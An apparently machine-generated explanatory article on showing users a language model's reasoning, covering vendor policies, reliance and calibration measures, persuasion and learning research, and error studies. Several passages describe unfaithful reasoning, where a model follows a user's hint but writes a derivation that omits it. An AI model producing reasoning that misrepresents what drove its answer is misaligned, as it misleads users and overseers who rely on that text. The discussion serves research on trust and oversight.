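# Showing users a language model's reasoning: effects on understanding, trust and learning

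## What users are shown and how its effect is measured

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots, tutoring programs and many decision aids run on such models, and they often show step-by-step reasoning beside their answers. *Displayed reasoning* is any text of this kind that a system shows to support its answer, wherever the text comes from. A reader might use it to check the answer, understand the problem or learn a method for next time. It might also simply make the answer look better supported than it is. Researchers study which of these effects occur, and for whom.

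Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. In its reasoning, the model divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, and then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21. Dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21.

Models generate such steps because the steps improve the answer. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can use an intermediate result once it has written it out. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide to its V4 models, gives accuracy as the purpose of the text. Programmers at first got the effect by adding a request such as "let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, produce the steps without any such request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*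 puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, or word pieces, per answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) points out that developers devised these methods to raise models' performance, and that the text only later came to serve as an explanation for users. Researchers have mostly kept judging it by the standards of model performance.

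### The forms of displayed reasoning

A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model generates before its final answer, shown in full. In this working draft, the model restates the question, tries approaches, drops some of them and repeats checks. Few readers will finish the trace for a hard problem.

A *reasoning summary* is a shortened, rewritten version of the trace. A second model usually writes it. Summaries vary considerably in how much argument they contain. The one in Anthropic's divisor example is almost entirely arithmetic, so a reader can check it line by line. OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, contains nothing that would help a reader who doubted the answer. It includes the answer, Paris, and a remark that this is well known, but most of it concerns whether to add a hint of the city's charm and how to keep the reply brief.

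An *after-the-fact explanation*, which papers call "post-hoc", is a justification that a model generates once the answer is fixed. For example, a chatbot produces one when a user asks "why?" after receiving an answer. A different model can also write the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek V3 argue that answers from DeepSeek R1 were correct.

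Tutoring programs show another form, the *worked solution*, which is a tidy derivation for a learner to study. A model may produce it while solving the problem or by working backwards from a teacher's answer, and a teacher may have checked it. It is meant to help the learner solve the next problem alone, whereas a chatbot's user mostly wants to know whether to believe the current answer.

Experiments compare one or more of these forms with an *answer-only* condition, in which people see the answer and no reasoning. Layout and timing also vary. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a full trace first, with the model's answer hidden behind a button, and showed others a summary and the answer together. Both arrangements differ from ChatGPT's, which the researchers note typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can open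 or ignore. Lim and colleagues call the visible form a "reasoning representation" to distinguish it from the underlying trace, since the same solution can appear as a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller questions.

### What products show in late 2026

The large American companies withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning. Anthropic states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, though programmers can get a summary written by a different model. On its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they must request the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. It wrote its reasoning documentation for GPT-5.5, but *Using GPT-6* refers programmers to the same documentation, and Vercel, a cloud company that relays requests to many firms' models, gives sample code for requesting a reasoning summary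 from GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, says that Google also provides summaries on request and charges for the full reasoning text, which stays hidden.

These defaults are for programmers, and they matter because most products built on a model come from someone other than its maker. A tutoring company that builds on Claude Fable 5.2 with the default settings receives an empty field in place of the reasoning. Its pupils see reasoning only if the company turns on the summary or has the model write out a solution as part of its answer.

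Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, show users more of the reasoning. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a field beside the answer, and its reasoning mode is on by default. *Use thinking models*, from Kimi K3.1 Pro's maker, Moonshot AI, describes the same arrangement. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can read everything it writes.

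OpenAI advises programmers not to show end users the full trace from its own open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, whereas an earlier DeepSeek guide invited users to "view, display, and distill" the trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) lets programmers use the full trace for analysis and safety research, but warns that it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions the programmer meant to keep private. It recommends showing a summary written by a second model, which also blocks harmful passages, and says ChatGPT works this way.

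*Distilling* here means training another model on the reasoning text, and American companies keep that text secret largely to prevent this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop others from distilling the model's abilities, often through thousands of fake accounts. Android Authority reported that Google's security staff had described a similar campaign to coax Gemini into revealing more of its reasoning. Copying was already a concern when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons for hiding the chain of thought, which included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. OpenAI added that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one not trained to follow its content rules. OpenAI's later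 *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the reason as "for safety".

Companies also have practical reasons to show less reasoning. Anthropic's main argument for omitting even the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. When Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in its developer tools in 2025, programmers protested that they could no longer find out why their applications failed. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change cosmetic and said very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app anyway. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply from the company conceded the programmers' point and said raw thoughts might become a critical requirement as models do more of their work inside the reasoning.

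None of these statements cites evidence on whether people judge answers better with or without the reasoning. Google comes closest by advising programmers who get an unexpected response to study the summary to see how the model reached its conclusion. That advice rests on the substantial assumption that the summary reflects the model's process.

Company policy also limits which models researchers can use to study full traces. Palod and colleagues took their traces from DeepSeek R1 because companies with closed models do not release them. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the answer-only and summary conditions but had to use a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full trace. They picked problems on which the two models did equally well, but differences between the full-trace group and the others could still come from how the smaller model writes.

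### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is *sound* if its steps are true and support the conclusion. It is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The divisor problem can illustrate how reasoning may have either property without the other.

Suppose the user's message includes the remark "I think it's 21", and the model chooses 21 because of it, then writes the three divisions above. The reasoning is sound, because every line is true and the conclusion follows, but it is unfaithful, because it omits the remark that determined the answer. If the user had guessed 7, the model might have answered 7 and written a different derivation to support it.

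Now suppose there is no remark, and in the second division the model writes that 462 is 3 times 147 plus 11, when the remainder should be 21. It carries the 11 forward correctly and concludes that the greatest common divisor is 1. This reasoning is unsound, but it is still faithful because the written error produced the wrong answer.

Soundness and faithfulness matter to different readers. A reader who only wants to know whether 21 is the right answer needs sound reasoning, and can check the arithmetic regardless of where it came from. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know whether the system will behave the same way tomorrow, or whether a stray remark swayed it, and even careful reading of the text can't establish that. Models' written reasoning is unsound or unfaithful often enough that researchers have measured both rates. Palod and colleagues therefore reject the common reading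 of traces as records of how the model reached its answer. Fernandes and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of accuracy and study how the trace, as part of the interface, changes what users do.

A summary may represent the trace fairly while the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A summary may also hide a faulty step that a reader of the full trace could have caught. Even a full trace may leave out part of the work. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can do more of its processing outside the written text than earlier models could.

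### Trust, reliance, understanding and learning

Studies of displayed reasoning measure at least four different outcomes, and a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in another.

*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire asking people how dependable or competent they find the system. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting or following the system's answer. The two can differ, and when they do, the outcome for a patient or a tax return depends on reliance. People can rate a system as untrustworthy and still follow it because they have nothing better, or rate it highly and overrule it on a question they already know the answer to.

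A person may understand the solution, meaning they see why each step is there, or understand the system, meaning they know how it came to its answer. A sound derivation that does not reflect how the system reached its answer can help people understand the solution but not the system. Lim and colleagues test understanding of the solution by asking people to identify the key step and the earlier steps it depends on, and separately by asking them to locate an error in the reasoning. Many other studies ask people how well they understood, which measures their impression of their own understanding.

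*Learning* is what a person retains once the system is no longer available. Researchers measure it by the *learning gain*, the improvement on problems that the person later solves without help. High scores during practice do not establish learning, because a learner can copy a full solution from the screen. A *judgement of learning*, the learner's own estimate of how much they have learned, does not establish it either, but researchers can compare it with the learning gain to see how accurate the estimate is.

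### Measures of acceptance and confidence

A measure of reliance needs to show separately how often people accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Rejecting right answers is *under-reliance*, and accepting wrong answers is *over-reliance*. A single rate of agreement with the system combines the two, so a display that persuaded people to accept every answer would score very well.

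How researchers record acceptance also affects how their results can be interpreted. Palod and colleagues show people an answer and ask whether it is correct. Fernandes and colleagues have people solve the problem themselves with the model's help. In a design like theirs, a final answer that matches the model's may mean that the person followed the model, or that the person would have reached it anyway. Palod and colleagues try to rule out independent solving by having secondary-school graduates judge answers to questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The questions are hard enough that few of these graduates could solve them, but close enough to their schooling that they can follow an explanation. The results therefore describe people who cannot check the answer, although many users can.

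From the two acceptance rates come two further quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. *Readiness to accept* is the person's general tendency to say yes, whatever the answer. The simplest index of sensitivity is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Psychologists often prefer an index called *d′* ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise. It converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, written *z*, before subtracting:

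*d′* = *z*(right answers accepted) − *z*(wrong answers accepted)

The *criterion*, the matching index of readiness to accept, is minus the average of the same two *z* values. Zero means the person leans neither way, and the further the criterion falls below zero, the readier the person is to say yes.

Palod and colleagues use a different pair of measures. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that people accept. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and *precision* is the share that are right. False trust usefully shows how often a user's "yes" is a mistake, but it depends heavily on how often the model errs. If the model is never wrong, false trust is zero, however carelessly people read.

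The basic measure for confidence is *calibration bias*, a person's mean stated confidence minus the share of questions they got right. Someone who is 90% sure on every question and right on half of them has a bias of +40 percentage points. Because this is an average, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. The *Brier score* avoids this by squaring the gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) on each question, then averaging the squares; lower is better. For example, three people might each get five of ten questions right. The first reports 50% confidence every time and has a bias of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. The second reports 90% on the five right answers and 10% on the five wrong ones, and also has a bias of zero, but a Brier score of 0.01. The third reports 90% throughout and has a Brier score of 0.41. Only the second person's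 confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, a property that Fernandes and colleagues call *metacognitive sensitivity*.

In their study, participants rated confidence in their own response on a slider with 100 steps. Other studies ask how confident people are in the system's answer. A display could raise confidence in the system's answer without changing people's confidence in their own response, so the two kinds of rating need separate treatment.

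### How the same display can help and harm

Suppose that people who see only a model's answers accept 75% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and that when they also see the reasoning, they accept 90% and 70%. Whether showing the reasoning improves their judgements overall depends on how often the model is right.

| Per 100 questions | Model right on 80, answer-only | Model right on 80, with reasoning | Model right on 50, answer-only | Model right on 50, with reasoning |
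|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 72 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 6 | 25 | 15 |
| **Correct judgements** | **70** | **78** | **62.5** | **60** |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 14 | 25 | 35 |
| False trust | 14% | 16% | 40% | 44% |

The display raises correct judgements from 70% to 78% with the better model but lowers them from 62.5% to 60% with the weaker one. People behave identically in both cases, and the results differ only because the better model gets more questions right. If *p* is the share of questions the model gets right, the display adds 15 points of correct judgements on that share and removes 20 points on the rest, so the net change is 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is 20/35, or about 57%. The display increases correct judgements overall only when the model's accuracy is above that level, but it increases over-reliance with both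 models.

The overall rate is a poor guide by itself, even when it improves. A user who accepted every answer from the better model without reading the reasoning would be correct 80% of the time, compared with 78% for people who read it. With that model, showing the reasoning leads users to accept 12 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is plausible in medicine but unlikely for film recommendations.

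Whether these people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones depends on the measure. The difference between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 25 points to 20, but *d′* rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.76, because a step from 75% to 90% is longer on the bell curve than the percentages suggest. The criterion moves much further, from −0.34 to −0.90. The display mainly made people say yes more often, which a study reporting only the small gain in *d′* would miss.

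Experimenters tend to choose a low value of *p*. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, and the models were right on five of the ten problems that Fernandes and colleagues used. A low value is useful because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model are almost always correct, so experimenters could not tell careful readers from credulous ones. But 50% is below the break-even point of the invented case, and current models do far better than that on many everyday questions. An overall score from such an experiment therefore does not apply to a product. The two acceptance rates transfer somewhat better because they can be combined with the product's own accuracy, provided that its users accept and reject answers much as participants did in the experiment.

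## Why a written derivation might help or mislead a reader

Displayed reasoning should lead readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones if they use it to check the answers. If it mainly makes answers look better supported, it should lead readers to accept more of both. The theories behind these predictions mostly predate reasoning models and come from research on persuasion, teaching and earlier decision aids.

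### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In the paper's main example, a program reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. A person who sees only this answer must either solve the maze or trust the program. If the program also draws its route, the person can trace it quickly and will notice if it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can be very slow to find but are quick to check.

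Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did so in all five comparisons where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and in three of the 24 where it did not. In those three, the team did equally well when it saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. All 29 comparisons therefore fit the idea that explanations help a team outperform both members only when they allow verification, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations met that test themselves, after the results had been published. Most of the 21 failures involved explanations that highlighted words or factors that had influenced the AI. Seven comparisons used written rationales, the type of explanation most similar to displayed reasoning, and four of these allowed verification by Fok and Weld's count.

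How well readers can check a derivation also depends on what they know. In the divisor example, a reader who doesn't know the method can confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but can't tell from three lines of division that no larger number does. A reader who knows the method well can do the divisions about as fast as they can read them. A derivation helps most when the reader can follow a solution but would take much longer to find one.

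A derivation with a false step may still end in the right answer, so finding a mistake doesn't prove the answer wrong. The reader then has to solve the problem from scratch, or may wrongly reject the answer. Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, as long as the reader can check the reasoning.

### When checking is worth the effort

A reader who could check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort and rewards of engaging with a problem against simply accepting the AI's answer. They give no formula, but a simple rule captures much of the idea. Check when

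chance of error × chance of finding it × loss > effort

The loss is what the reader avoids by catching the error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds a formal model of paid reviewers from similar components.

Suppose a wrong answer wastes 60 minutes of the reader's time. Checking the answer alone takes 4 minutes and finds half of the errors, while checking it with the reasoning on screen takes 1 minute and finds 80%.

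| Model's error rate | Answer-only: expected saving from a 4-minute check | With reasoning: expected saving from a 1-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 minutes, so check | 9.6 minutes, so check |
| 5% | 1.5 minutes, so accept | 2.4 minutes, so check |
| 1% | 0.3 minutes, so accept | 0.48 minutes, so accept |

Checking is worth the reader's time only when the model's error rate is above about 13% with the answer alone, or about 2% with the reasoning. Good reasoning therefore keeps people checking for longer as models improve, but they eventually stop. Near the threshold, a better model can lead readers to miss more errors. With the answer alone, checking is just worthwhile at an error rate of 14%, and the reader misses 7 errors per 100 answers. At 13%, the reader stops checking and misses all 13. Stopping is still sensible by this rule, because it saves the reader four minutes on every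 answer.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers how long to check, rather than only whether to check. In one example, an error wastes ten hours if the reviewer misses it and ten minutes if the reviewer catches it, and finding an error takes five minutes on average. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes when the model errs 10% of the time and under a minute when it errs 1% of the time. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, it is best not to check at all.

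The chance of finding an error may fall as well, because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep reviewers checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. There is some evidence that people do check less carefully when the AI is better. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

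Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants. People picked a maze's true exit from four options, usually with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow than a drawn route, did not reduce over-reliance compared with the answer alone. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. When the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

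These results support the account, but in a setting that strongly favors it. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully would find the error. When a language model gives a wrong answer, the flaw in its derivation can be subtle or involve a fact the reader doesn't know. The reader may then have almost no chance of finding the flaw, even if the derivation is easy to read.

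Readers also have to guess the error rate. Qi and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that people who overrate an AI can cut their effort so much that a more capable system produces worse joint results. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks a model errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task at the 10% error rate, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested the idea only on AI reviewers. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when their instructions understated the error rate tenfold, and in none when the instructions gave the true rate.

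### How reasoning can persuade without informing

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey, found that some users verify only results that seem suspicious, so they would miss errors that are hard to spot. Displayed reasoning may therefore lower a reader's estimate of the error rate even as it makes checking easier. In the table above, a reader who sees the reasoning of a model that errs 5% of the time should check it, but a reader who believes from reading it that the rate is 1% will accept the answer unchecked.

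A written derivation might mislead readers partly because people can mistake *fluency*, the ease with which a text reads, for truth or for their own understanding. Language models write orderly prose whether or not the content is right, so fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. In research that Fernandes and colleagues review, fluent explanations made people feel they understood more without improving their comprehension. Users may also credit themselves with the AI's competence.

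A related effect is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Rozenblit and Keil identified in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

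Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their understanding by writing explanations themselves. A chatbot user who reads a finished derivation doesn't take that test, and so may continue to overestimate how much they understand. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* gives one reason explanations may strengthen this illusion: people assume that understanding what happens means understanding why it happens. If so, the risk should be greater when a model explains how a drug works than when it sets out a routine calculation, which is closer to a procedure.

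*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the best-known evidence that an explanation can persuade without any content. Experimenters asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. When the experimenter had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none.

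Later work suggests that people don't always ignore the content of a reason. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier requests and found that people complied less when the reason was something the asker could control.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On most trust questions, the median answer was higher in both explanation groups than in the group without explanations. When the app recommended a salad, four of the ten people in each explanation group chose it, compared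 with none in the other group.

With ten people per group, this evidence is only suggestive. The empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading them said they wanted that result, so the promise may have influenced them more than the empty reason did.

Poor explanations can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), an image-classification study, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Text that looks like a reason may persuade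 people who barely read it but put off people who read it properly.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, the *elaboration likelihood model*, explains both reactions. People who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments. Others rely on cues, such as the number of arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students the exam would not affect agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three, even if the arguments were weak. Among students who expected to take the exam, adding strong arguments increased agreement and adding weak ones reduced it.

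Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, draw on this work to suggest that longer displayed reasoning could make people more willing to accept an answer. They also note that a model's reasoning often contains self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of doubt that an advocate would leave out.

### Learning from a solution

The accounts based on checking treat a reader's effort as something to reduce, but a learner may need to make some of that effort. A route drawn through a maze shows whether that maze has an exit but teaches little about solving the next one.

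Worked solutions often help beginners. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that pupils who studied worked algebra solutions later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than pupils who had practised by solving problems. Sweller attributes this *worked-example effect* to the limits of working memory, which holds only a few items at once. A beginner who is searching for the next step has little capacity left to notice the pattern, and a worked solution removes the search. The advantage shrinks as learners gain expertise and can reverse, because someone who already knows the pattern learns little from reading each step and misses the practice of solving the problem.

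How learners read the solution matters too. Michelene Chi and colleagues reported in 1989 that the students who learned most from worked physics examples explained the steps to themselves as they went, and noticed more often when they did not understand. Better students might just do this more, so in 1994 Chi's group ran an experiment, in which pupils prompted to explain each line of a text about blood circulation learned more than pupils who read it twice. For the divisor problem, self-explanation would mean asking why a number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147. If the displayed reasoning is very complete, a learner might have few gaps to fill, or might think there are none.

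Attempting a problem before seeing the solution can also help. Manu Kapur's research on *productive failure* found that pupils who struggled with an unfamiliar problem before being taught often understood the concept better than pupils who were taught first. In the attempt, pupils recall what they already know and notice what they lack, so they know what to look for in the solution. It also gives them better evidence of how much they have learned than reading an easy-to-follow solution does. Fernandes and colleagues similarly propose that chatbots draw out users' own reasoning before showing them the model's.

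### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree about length, and researchers sometimes misreport the disagreement. Fernandes and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues as predicting that effortful explanations reduce unwarranted reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues actually predict that over-reliance falls as explanations become easier to understand. Effort could still help if accepting the answer requires it. A display that withholds the answer until the reader has sat through the trace makes blind acceptance slower, so the reader has less to gain by accepting blindly.

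Persuasion theory also implies that longer reasoning will increase over-reliance among readers who don't weigh the steps. Comparing people who see the reasoning with people who see only the answer can separate this from the effort account. If the reasoning is too long to check, people who see it should accept wrong answers about as often as those who don't, as happened with the written maze directions. If length itself persuades, they should accept wrong answers more often. Extra steps might also make errors easier to find, in which case people should accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones.

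Readers might trust a full trace more than a summary because it is longer, or trust the summary more because it reads more easily and leaves out the false starts. Fernandes and colleagues used both ideas to predict that the full trace would produce at least as much trust as the summary.

The theories also differ on hard problems. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect explanations to reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard, but even when a large maze is hard to solve, a route through it is still fairly easy to trace. A reader who can't solve a problem in law or medicine may not be able to follow the derivation either. In that case, the reader can judge it only by its fluency and length, so showing the reasoning should increase over-reliance.

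Research on the worked-example effect suggests that beginners should see the solution first, whereas research on productive failure suggests that they should try the problem first. These findings may be compatible if seeing the solution mainly teaches a procedure and trying the problem mainly prepares learners to understand a concept. An experiment would then need to test learners on both the procedure and the concept.

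## Tests of whether models' written reasoning is sound and faithful

How much readers gain from checking or studying a derivation depends partly on how often it contains mistakes and what kind they are. Researchers can assess both without users by having experts or other models examine the text.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

Final-answer accuracy overstates how sound a model's reasoning is. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, as college algebra tutors. Evaluators posed as students and asked each model to guide them through the same 30 problems. The models reached the right final answer in 88.6% of the 150 conversations, but the two reviewers judged an average of 56.6% entirely correct. At least 32% of the conversations therefore reached the right answer but contained a mistake along the way.

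Some of these mistakes were wrong intermediate steps. In others, the model marked a correct step as wrong or rejected a student's correct answer. One mistake was enough to fail a long conversation, so the error rate per step was much lower than the share of conversations that failed. One reviewer passed 22 of o1-preview's 30 conversations and the other passed 15, so the figures for individual models are rough.

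Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, examined individual solution steps on problems chosen because models find them hard. GPT-4o correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in only 2 of 30 attempts, while o1 succeeded every time. On equations that require whole-number solutions, GPT-4o got 8 of 30 right and o1 got 25. Most wrong steps were procedural slips, such as faulty arithmetic or a miscopied number, and conceptual misunderstandings were rarer. A reader with a calculator can catch the arithmetic slips, but some wrong answers followed steps that were all coded as correct. The o1 model did the coding, including for its own solutions, and people verified only part of it, so o1 may have missed some mistakes.

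Full traces contain many errors that don't make the answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) linked each step in the traces it analysed to the later steps that relied on it, and found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct. A mistake in a trace is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it can mislead a student, since an abandoned step can look much like a valid one.

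### Errors in feedback to students

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took at the University of Munich. The model had the lecturer's solutions, yet 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error. Most of the errors were in feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed help. About 11% of that feedback was faulty, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers.

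Students could easily notice some of these errors. For example, the model rejected "0.3021 euros" because the lecturer's solution was "30 cents". Other feedback explained a concept wrongly in confident, well-formed prose. In one case it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. Herklotz and colleagues consider these errors more harmful, because beginners are unlikely to spot them and may absorb the wrong concept. Finding out whether they do requires experiments with a later test.

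Two of the 38 questions accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. On one, the model kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. On the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, as the number of children. Since errors cluster, a lecturer could probably find many of them by testing each question with a few sample answers beforehand.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect solutions and asked for the first wrong step, which a tutor has to find before explaining a student's mistake. Without a reference solution, the best performer was LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model built for teaching, which found the step in 55% of solutions to grade-school problems and 43% of solutions to harder ones. With a correct solution to compare against, it reached 64% and 50%. GPT-4o did about as well on the grade-school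 problems and somewhat worse on the harder ones.

Srivatsa and colleagues also had the models correct each student's solution while keeping the student's method. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, often left the original error in place and added more false steps that led to the reference answer. In one such case, it could solve the problem correctly on its own. The same could happen when a model writes a worked solution backwards from a teacher's answer, and a teacher who checks only the final answer would miss the errors.

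Studies disagree on how closely a model's skill at solving problems is tied to its skill at checking solutions. Srivatsa and colleagues found that whether a model could solve a problem barely predicted whether it could find the error in a student's solution. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a strong relationship, though with exceptions in both directions. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that models also often rejected valid derivations that reached the right answer by an unfamiliar route. This could harm students who use unusual but correct methods, and it could cause problems for products that use a second model to vet the reasoning they display.

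Newer models do better on at least one aspect of feedback, factual accuracy. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) checked tutors' replies for factual errors, such as wrong numbers or invented details of the student's work. GPT-5 scored between 95% and 97.5% for accuracy, and SocraticLM, an older tutoring model, scored about 50%. However, GPT-5 was also the judge, and a tutor can avoid factual errors by asking vague questions that never address the misconception. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a tutor admit when it cannot tell whether a solution is correct, which a factual accuracy score does not measure.

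### Where the strongest models still go wrong

Wrong final answers have become much rarer. Gupta and colleagues' five models missed 14.5% of college algebra problems when solving them directly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from current physics research, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Two cheaper models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 34 and 27, so the choice of model matters a great deal to a company building a tutoring program or decision aid.

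Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The physicists who had contributed those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. A reader who disagrees with a model's derivation on problems at this level may well be wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics tests and attributed only 19 to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. After the physicists repaired or removed the flawed questions, the model was right on 79% to 95% of attempts, depending on the test.

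The errors that remained differ from the slips that Zhang and Graf catalogued. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol had to derive three numbers and add them. In all four attempts it correctly derived 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. In another, it applied a standard argument about the centre of mass to the landing points of a projectile's fragments. The argument holds only at a single instant, and the fragments could land at different times. In other cases, its conclusion held for only some of the values the question allowed. Chandra and colleagues describe similar failures in other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, for instance, took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and used them in a four-dimensional problem.

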